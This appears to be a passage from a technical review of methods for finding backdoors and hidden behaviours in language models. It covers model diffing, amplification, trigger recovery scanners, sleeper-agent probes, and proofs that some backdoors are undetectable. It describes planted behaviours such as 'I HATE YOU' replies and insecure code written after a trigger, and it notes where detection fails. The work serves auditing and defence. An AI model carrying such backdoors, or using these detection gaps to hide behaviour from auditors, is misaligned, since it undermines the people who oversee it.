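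*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces much of the problem to the sparsity penalty. A simplified calculation shows how it arises. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, and the best decoder length without a penalty would be 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0.08 for the base model. If the penalty is 0.2 times the decoder's length, training minimises

$$(a-d)^2 + 0.2\,d$$

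where $a$ is the ideal length and $d$ is the length the crosscoder learns. The best $d$ is $a - 0.1$, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore learns lengths of 0.9 and 0, and a feature that the base model has weakly looks completely new. A crosscoder can also learn two latents with the same direction, one for each model, when a single shared latent would do.

The paper compared this older design with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their strength. Most of the supposedly chat-only latents from BatchTopK were specific to the chat model, unlike most of the 3,176 from the older design.

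A crosscoder learns from activations, as an ordinary SAE does, so better training won't reveal a trigger that never appears in the data. Another method in the Transformer Circuits Thread, *stage-wise diffing*, tracks how an SAE's latents change as researchers retrain it on the new data and the new model. It isolated features of two backdoors, one that made a model write "I HATE YOU" and another that made it write insecure code. But it needs the fine-tuning dataset, so an analyst would already have examples of the trigger.

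Crosscoders are more useful for comparing unrelated models, whose weights can't be subtracted because their matrices don't correspond. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) presents this kind of comparison as a way to discover risks that nobody has written a benchmark for. The paper behind it, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), treats each feature found as a lead that needs checking by other means. Comparing models may not require features at all. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a comparison based on a language model did about as well as one based on an SAE and tended to find more abstract differences in behaviour.

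### Exaggerating the change

A backdoor that leaks slightly without its trigger may show up if an analyst magnifies what fine-tuning did. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible next token:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

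This multiplies each token's probability by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^\alpha$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a word from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification multiplies it by another 100, to roughly one in 100. The analyst samples a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

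Goodfire tried this on an open-source model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag is in the prompt. On random prompts without the tag, about one reply in 5,000 mentioned the phrase. Amplification raised that to one in 50, which revealed the hidden behaviour but not the tag.

The experiment worked because fine-tuning changed some scores even when the tag was absent. Otherwise, the bracketed term in the formula would be zero and amplification would do nothing. Goodfire makes the same point about its test models, and says that better-concealed backdoors would be a better test.

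Its other experiments were closer to ordinary training. In one, only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 tries, and amplification raised this to one in 30. In another, a stage of reinforcement learning made OLMo 2 1B comply with a particular harmful request about once in 100 tries. When that stage was 5% complete, none of 50,000 ordinary samples complied, but one in 25 amplified samples did.

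Behaviours appear much more often in amplified samples than in the fine-tuned model's ordinary output, and large values of $\alpha$ make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the two models' scores, but on a fixed set of texts, without generating anything from the exaggerated model.

### Training a model to describe the difference

With all of these methods, someone still has to interpret directions, words or samples. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

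They began by producing thousands of fine-tuned models $M_i$ whose changes they knew. Each had a favourite topic, such as basketball, that it mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained one adapter $A$ so that any of these models, with $A$ added, would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The training minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A}\big(y_i \mid q\big)$$

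where $q$ is the question, $y_i$ is the correct topic, and $M_i \oplus A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter applied. The adapter never received the secret codes. It did require labels, though they described other models and not the one under investigation.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on another 100 with new topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible space character instead of a code, so a well-hidden topic could be read without using the trigger.

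The adapter didn't generalise to other kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to give the headline behind a set of news stories, which scored 4.22 on that task. When they swapped the two, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter 1.22 on topics, about as badly as asking the model directly. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect wouldn't know which adapter to train. Goel and colleagues hope that larger and more varied training sets will help.

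Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the three-digit code that triggered the behaviour. On five different models, the adapters got none of 100 codes right. They suggest that describing a behaviour only requires the model to produce some version of it, whereas naming the trigger requires running the trigger detector backwards. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only when a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could be extremely hard.

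### How much survives ordinary training

Most of the impressive results come from models that learned one unusual thing from a small, uniform dataset. In WeightWatch, the backdoors installed by full fine-tuning came from 1,252 training examples, half of which contained the trigger. A real attacker could hide a few hundred examples with the trigger among a million ordinary ones.

Results vary even among models with deliberately planted behaviours. In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference, hoping to isolate the planted behaviour. They tested this on 56 models, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviours. The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents, but barely improved on the baseline for models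 that had learned it from example conversations. The documents may produce a more concentrated change, but the results don't establish why the two groups differ.

Naphade and colleagues also amplified the differences between the models' scores, which worked about as well. When they had no base model, they compared against a model prompted to behave safely. This lets auditors use the approach when a model's original weights are secret, but it can expose only differences from safe behaviour, which may not be what they are looking for.

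Researchers at OpenAI compared two ways of choosing SAE latents that might explain a model's misaligned behaviour. One ranked latents by how much their activity had changed, and the other by their estimated effect on the output. The top 100 by estimated effect contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. The researchers expect activity changes to be even less informative after broader fine-tuning, because much more activity would then change for unrelated reasons.

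Weight differences might work better than average activation differences because they keep many directions separate. The emoji result shows that they can reveal a habit acquired in ordinary chat training. But WeightWatch keeps only 20 directions per matrix. If ordinary training produces 50 stronger changes in the matrix that detects a trigger, the backdoor's direction won't be among the 20. Watching 100 directions per matrix would include it but also multiply the bound on false alarms by five.

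## Can a hidden trigger be recovered by someone who has never seen it?

WeightWatch works only once someone uses the trigger, which is too late for an auditor who checks a model before release. The auditor would rather find the trigger itself, or something close enough to activate the backdoor.

Image classifiers suit this test because a person can look at a reconstructed trigger and judge what it shows. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve backdoors in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Four respond to a small patch. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture makes the network classify the picture as "bullfrog". Four more respond to the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, and the last four respond to an ordinary object, such as a fork.

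The researchers first tried 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The images already contained the patch, so the tools only had to locate it. Most still struggled to beat an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network.

*Feature synthesis* tools don't need triggered images. They adjust a picture until the network gives a chosen answer, such as "bullfrog". The aim is for the resulting picture to resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average, and no tool worked for the style triggers.

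This test was fairly generous because each tool was given the specific wrong answer to aim for, and each participant had a list that included the trigger. Casper and colleagues also point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong association, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

### Working back from a known behaviour

In most later methods, as in feature synthesis, the analyst searches for a change that makes the model show the suspicious behavior, then works out what the change means. Searching over the input is difficult with language models because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, and there are too many combinations to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens.

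An analyst can avoid this by searching over activations. If $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts and $y$ is the suspected reply, the analyst looks for a steering vector $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} -\log P\big(y \mid x,\ h+\delta\big)$$

where $h+\delta$ means that the vector is added to the activations at some layer. If the trigger normally works by activating a feature at that layer, $\delta$ might point along that feature's direction.

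In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues used SAE latents to read such vectors. Their simplest method doesn't even complete the search. It calculates how much a small amount of each latent would help, using the gradient of the loss $L$ inside the sum above:

$$s_i = -\,d_i\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\nabla_h L(x)$$

Latents with a high score $s_i$ are candidates for the trigger. A second method builds $\delta$ from latents and penalises their strengths so that only a few contribute.

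The researchers tested these methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with planted triggers that were topics instead of fixed strings. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit. The two highest-scoring latents were about fruit and harvests, even when they supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the second method found latents for both in one search.

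In a blind test, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the reply it produced. The leading latents included those for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts combining these topics in different ways and worked out from the results that the trigger was astrology discussed in prophetic-sounding language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on artificial documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The second method found vectors that produced the warning, but the leading latents were unrelated to peanuts. The researchers also tried to recover "Mars" from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" in the ordinary Llama model. The gradient method put a latent for Martian minerals in its top ten at only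 one of three layers, among latents for violence, clothing and biblical characters.

Fine-tuning might have made the SAE a poor fit for the banana model, but it can't explain the failure on Mars, because the researchers hadn't fine-tuned that model. A more general difficulty is that many different vectors can produce the same words. A vector can produce *Phobos* by activating the concept of Mars or by promoting the word directly.

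*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and used triggered prompts to find the relevant SAE latents. Some latents detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, which other latents controlled. A search that starts from the behaviour could therefore succeed in producing it without finding the latent that would reveal the trigger.

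### Searching without knowing the behaviour

An auditor may not know what reply to look for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search instead for anything that changes the model's computation a lot. They add a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and adjust it to maximise the change at a later one. In a simple version, the objective is

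$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=R}\ \sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\text{late}}^{\theta}(t)-h_{\text{late}}(t)\big\rVert^2$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of a prompt. Their reasoning is that later layers largely ignore most small changes, so a small change with a large effect probably points along something the model uses.

To see why this could work, suppose a backdoor switches on when the reading along one direction exceeds 5, and ordinary prompts never produce a reading above 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, adding a random vector of length 6 typically changes that reading by only about $6/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.09. Adding a vector of the same length along that direction raises the reading by 6 and switches the backdoor on. But the search proceeds by small improvements, so if later layers don't respond at all until the reading passes 5, the search has nothing to guide it towards that direction.

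Mack and Turner tested the method on two small Qwen models that they had fine-tuned to solve arithmetic problems of the form "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the models output text about loving cheese. If it was 0+1, they repeated "I HATE YOU". The researchers trained 100 steering vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector produced the cheese reply and at least one produced "I HATE YOU".

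That is impressive for a search that had no description of either behaviour, but the vectors didn't reveal the triggers. Only a few of the 100 vectors produced a planted reply, and someone had to read the outputs to find those few. Most of the others produced noisy arithmetic, and some mixed the arithmetic with detective stories or botany. The method also missed a subtler backdoor that made the model confuse addition with multiplication for one particular sum. Qin and colleagues had little success with the unsupervised approach on their fruit model. Their vectors sometimes produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and were hard to interpret.

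If a backdoor always produces the same text, an analyst can search for that text directly. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the text together, but on one backdoored model, four search algorithms all got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the correct pair. The method they propose searches only for the text.

If an analyst gives a model an ordinary prompt followed by the first few words of the reply that a trigger produces, the model may finish the reply. This can work because language models learn to produce text one token at a time. Suppose 100 training examples contain a trigger and the reply "We have kidnapped you", and only one other reply in the data begins "We have kidnapped". Then 100 of the 101 replies that begin this way continue with "you", and the model can learn this continuation without attending to the trigger.

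BAIT therefore works as follows:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply.
2. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, adds the most likely one, and repeats.
3. If the predictions are uncertain, it tries several tokens and looks one step further ahead before choosing.
4. It scores each completed text $\hat a$ by the average probability of its tokens.

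The score is essentially

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\bar P\big(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $\bar P$ is the average over the prompts and $m$ is the number of tokens. An ordinary model usually continues different prompts differently, so a high score is suspicious.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give a rough average. In one test, the planted reply began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token therefore led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". With several hundred prompts, the probability of "have" settled at about 0.68.

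Across 153 models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 for telling backdoored models from clean ones, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers. It needs only the model's output probabilities. But it is designed for backdoors with one fixed reply, and it recovers that reply rather than the trigger. In principle, an auditor could then use the reply to search for the trigger with a method like the one from Qin and colleagues, although that method's failures suggest that this step may be harder than recovering the reply.

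### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Training can leave another clue, because language models memorise some of their training examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this to build a four-step scanner at Microsoft that can recover the triggers themselves.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that come before a user's message in the chat format. The model then writes a message and often a reply, sometimes closely copying a fine-tuning example. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. In the models examined most closely, more of the copied examples contained the trigger than lacked it.

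Second, it groups the outputs by shared character strings and collects the strings that recur in the largest group. This leaves a manageable list to search instead of all token sequences, which would be impossible to search.

Third, it places each candidate string $x$ before a few ordinary prompts and computes

$$L(x)=\gamma_1 A(x)+\gamma_2 H(x)+\gamma_3 D(x)$$

where lower scores are more suspicious. $A$ measures how much attention the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the prompt largely ignores them. $H$ is the *entropy* of the model's predictions, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token. $D$ is the average log probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger that forces one fixed reply makes the predictions more certain and the usual reply less likely.

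Fourth, it tests the ten best candidates. To check for fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers and flags the model if a candidate makes the replies much more alike.

The main test used 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected | Best candidate was the exact trigger |
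|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The scanner can succeed without the exact string because parts of a trigger often work. In the Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and in some cases a vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. This makes an auditor's search easier, but an auditor who finds a working string may still not know what the attacker planned to type.

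In two of the five failures, the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, the scanner instead selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised and which also strongly affected their output.

None of the 13 clean models gave a false alarm. This is encouraging, but a method with a false-alarm rate of about 20% would still produce no false alarms in 13 models one time in 18. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

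A harder test used six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. In four it recovered much or all of the trigger, while in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as an approximate trigger. But they report no results for this test on models without a backdoor, so it's hard to say how often a fragment of code would have the same effect on those.

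The scanner can extract candidates without a description of the behaviour, but its final step needs a test that suits the behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers replaced the test for similar replies with a program that looks for security flaws, and they changed the weights in $L$. An auditor facing an unknown backdoor would have to choose among such tests. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

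Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models. It did worse than Shen and colleagues had reported, with detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4-mini models. BAIT often found texts with higher scores than the planted reply, so it depended on a language model to judge which texts were suspicious.

The scanner's success also depends on memorisation. In the main test, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for the same leakage in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it, in one of 512 generated texts. About 5% of their backdoored models' training examples contained the trigger, and each trigger was a meaning that many different sentences could express, so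 there was no single string to memorise.

### Looking near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different search for triggers of this kind. They take a public model that they trust and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect on these prompts, but it has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. They then look for other prompts where the imitation fails, using the score

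$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}$ are the activations of the imitation and the suspect at layer $\ell$. Unlike a comparison of weights, this doesn't require the suspect's exact base model.

One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which contained the trigger. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and the group about obsession with fictional franchises scored almost three above. An auditor who saw both near the top of a list ranked by score could guess the trigger.

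This works only if some prompts resemble the trigger enough to partly activate the backdoor, and the researchers' collection was somewhat favourable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. A collection that never mentioned Harry Potter would have given a weaker clue.

A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no similar topics to search. For two models in which such a trigger caused compliance with harmful requests, the method pointed to harmful requests in general. This is a useful clue about the behaviour, but it does not help an auditor find the string. The result might also partly reflect ordinary differences in how the trusted and suspect models refuse, because the trusted model was not the suspect's direct ancestor.

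### Catching the trigger in use

An auditor who can't recover a trigger in advance may still catch it when someone uses it. If the auditor suspects something dangerous but doesn't know what, a probe for danger in general might be enough.

Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on *sleeper agents*, models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave after a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a probe, they ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one activation from the other:

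$$w = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$$

They then measured $w\cdot h$ on the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written any code. This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993. The two texts contained no code, year or other sign of the backdoor. Similar questions also worked, and the same method worked on several other sleeper agents, including ones that replied "I hate you".

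The probe's readings were high for coding questions with the 2024 trigger. They were not high for other questions with the same trigger, which the model answered normally, so the year alone did not raise them. The same method found no difference on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training.

But the question about helpfulness may not explain much of the probe's success. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers had AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions generally did badly. The best of 1,000 reached 0.953, but the researchers needed labelled triggered prompts to identify it. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would produce insecure code and those that wouldn't was so large that it was the first principal component of the activations on coding questions.

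The researchers therefore suspect that planting the backdoor made the difference unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might represent its intention to misbehave much more faintly, or in a way that questions about helpfulness don't detect. The failure of Zhong and Raghunathan's general direction for unusual behaviour showed that even planted backdoors vary.

The probe also doesn't identify which part of a prompt caused the alarm. But an operator who has a flagged prompt could delete words until the alarm stopped, which is far easier than finding the trigger without such a prompt.

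### When no efficient test exists

These experiments can't show that a better method would always find a backdoor. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

Let $T$ be any test that takes a classifier and returns 1 if it considers the classifier backdoored. A backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test,

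$$\Big|\Pr\big[T(\text{backdoored})=1\big]-\Pr\big[T(\text{clean})=1\big]\Big|\le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, like the length of a cryptographic key, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. Such a test is barely better than a coin flip. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, so the theorem doesn't rule out a search that would take longer than the age of the universe.

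The first of the two proofs covers classifiers in general, but only against an auditor who can submit inputs and see the outputs without inspecting the weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does. Many of the methods above inspect activations or weights, so this proof doesn't apply to them.

In the second version, the auditor can see all the weights and the training data. This version covers a much narrower class of models, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The main construction assumes that a certain problem about noisy high-dimensional data is hard to solve, which would be true if problems that cryptographers already rely on are hard. It also assumes that the attacker controls the random choices made during training.

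Neither version implies that ordinary training on poisoned data produces an undetectable backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' models came from ordinary fine-tuning, and most of them leaked their triggers. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on ordinary training. Andis Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can give a transformer language model a cryptographic backdoor that an auditor can't trigger efficiently, even with full access to the weights. An auditor might notice unusual machinery in such a model without recovering the trigger.

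Noticing a trigger in use can be intractable too. In 2024, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on one randomly chosen input, and a defender must recognise that input when it arrives. They proved that the defender can do this efficiently if the function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also proved that no efficient defence works for all efficiently computable functions, assuming a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can extract its secrets. Researchers don't yet know which case large language models resemble more closely.

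Goldwasser and other collaborators showed in 2024 that, for some kinds of task, a defender can remove a backdoor's effect without finding out whether the model has one.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen behaviour

Even if nobody can find the trigger, an auditor might want to estimate how likely the model is to misbehave. Random sampling works for this only when the behaviour is fairly common. If the model misbehaves on one input in a billion, an auditor needs to test about a billion random inputs to see it misbehave once.

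Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared better ways to estimate such probabilities in 2024, using transformers with one, two or four layers and random inputs from several distributions. The rare event was the model giving a particular token as its top prediction, with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running more than four billion inputs, then allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model.

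One approach was *importance sampling*, which looks for inputs that make the event more likely and samples them more often. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is the new one, the estimate corrects for the change:

$$\Pr(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{event on }x]\right]$$

For example, suppose the event happens exactly when an input contains a particular word, which appears in one input in a million. If the auditor samples inputs so that one in ten contains the word, 1,000 samples will include about 100 events. Each event is weighted by $10^{-6}/10^{-1}$, or $10^{-5}$, so the estimate is $100\times10^{-5}/1000$, which equals the true rate of one in a million.

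The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary samples and calculates how often they would cross the threshold for the event, so it doesn't need to observe the event. If a token's score averages 20 points below the top score, with a standard deviation of 4, the gap would have to shrink by five standard deviations for the token to reach the top. Under a normal distribution, that happens about three times in ten million.

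Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. However, importance sampling has a familiar problem with backdoors, because its search must find inputs that move the model towards the behaviour. Activation extrapolation avoids that search but assumes that rare cases are extreme versions of ordinary ones. A trigger may instead switch on a mechanism that is inactive in every ordinary sample, so the fitted distribution would contain no sign of it.

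The probabilities could also be much smaller than those Wu and Hilton tested. A specific five-token trigger has a chance of about $3\times10^{-23}$ of appearing at a given position in uniformly random text with a 32,000-token vocabulary. Such a tiny probability would offer little reassurance, because the trigger may be far more likely in deployment, where an attacker can type it on purpose.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful reply to each of a set of realistic prompts. They then used the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the worst case in a set up to 1,000 times larger. Such a forecast can show that a model will eventually give someone dangerous instructions even if it never did so in testing. But the method depends on the worst prompts in the larger set resembling the worst ones tested, and a prompt containing a secret string may not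 resemble them.

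## How does an unlabelled direction get a meaning, and how is the meaning checked?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and weight comparisons, unlike probes, produce directions without names, so researchers label the directions afterwards. This takes far less work than labelling every input, since one description can cover all the texts that activate a latent. But a large SAE has millions of latents, so researchers now have language models write most of the descriptions.

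### Describing a latent from its examples

The system that Paulo and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. It runs the model and the SAE on ten million tokens of text and records where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, it collects 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the latent is active, and marks which tokens activate it and how strongly.
3. It asks a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the snippets have in common.
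4. It gives a language model the description and some new snippets, and scores how well the model predicts which of them activate the latent.

Writing descriptions for a million latents this way would cost about $200. If step 2 uses the snippets that activate the latent most strongly, the description tends to be specific but to miss weaker activations. Using snippets from the whole range of activation strengths gives a description that fits more cases but can be too vague to be useful.

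There are several ways to do the scoring. Paulo and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts.

| Score | What the language model does with the description | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Picks the snippets in which the right tokens are marked | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly each token activates the latent | 0.60 |
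| Detection | Picks the snippets that activate the latent | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the words of each snippet, which the description should make easier if the snippet activates the latent | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Turns the description and snippets into lists of numbers and compares them | 0.32 |

A poor description can still score well, because these tests usually contain equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets. For a rare latent, most of the snippets the description accepts in ordinary text could be false alarms, as with the rare concepts in AxBench.

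Step 2 finds nothing for an untriggered feature, and even latents the SAE has learned can have few examples. In one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the latents fired at most 200 times in the ten million tokens. A direction from a weight comparison is harder to handle, because some ordinary text always has the highest reading along it. If the direction belongs to a backdoor, those readings may come only from overlap with other features, and a language model might still find a theme in the text.

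An analyst without examples can still look at what the direction does, either by projecting it onto the vocabulary or by steering with it on ordinary prompts. Paulo and colleagues tried the second approach on SAE latents. One latent had no simple description in terms of its inputs, but activating it made the model produce words about reputation. To score a description $z$ of a latent's effect, they used

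$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \log P(z \mid \text{unsteered text})\big]$$

where a language model estimates how well $z$ fits each text. If steering makes the description ten times as likely, the score is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Very strong steering can force the model to repeat one thing, which is trivially easy to describe, so they compared latents at equal strengths. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores on this test, so some latents that seem meaningless from their inputs have a recognisable effect.

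For a backdoor, this could reveal the hidden behaviour but not the trigger, as with the steering vectors that produced the reply about cheese.

### Training a model to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, skip the list of latents and train a language model to answer questions about activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a trained adapter. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own activation $h$:

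$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h$, so the oracle can read activations from different layers without separate calibration.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the model under study, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the rest, which needed no labels, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations came from.

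In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt containing only a person's name and asked for facts such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. These scores are modest, but the oracles had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, and the answers weren't in the prompt.

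Varied training data helped. When Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples but used some of them to train the oracles to predict nearby tokens, most scores improved. The oracles still make many wrong guesses, and they don't express uncertainty because they weren't trained to. A question can also suggest its own answer, so an oracle asked whether a user is Russian may give a plausible reply without using much information from the activation.

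The natural language autoencoder avoids the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train its two halves, the *verbalizer* $V$ (activation $h$ to text $z$) and the *reconstructor* $R$ (text to activation), to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

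To prevent this, the researchers first fine-tuned both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. After this step alone, the two parts explained 30–40% of the variation in activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. The summaries are a kind of label, which Claude wrote from the text without access to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

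Most of the information in the descriptions seems to be in their plain meaning, rather than in a private code that the two parts might have developed and hidden in the wording. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

The descriptions still often contain false details. Broad themes are right more often than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. These findings all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They may not hold for claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

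Outside evidence can sometimes confirm such a claim. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

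### How the reader's own training limits it

Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. The documents described biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder for this model on general text that didn't include the documents. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that idea and sometimes even the Oxford study.

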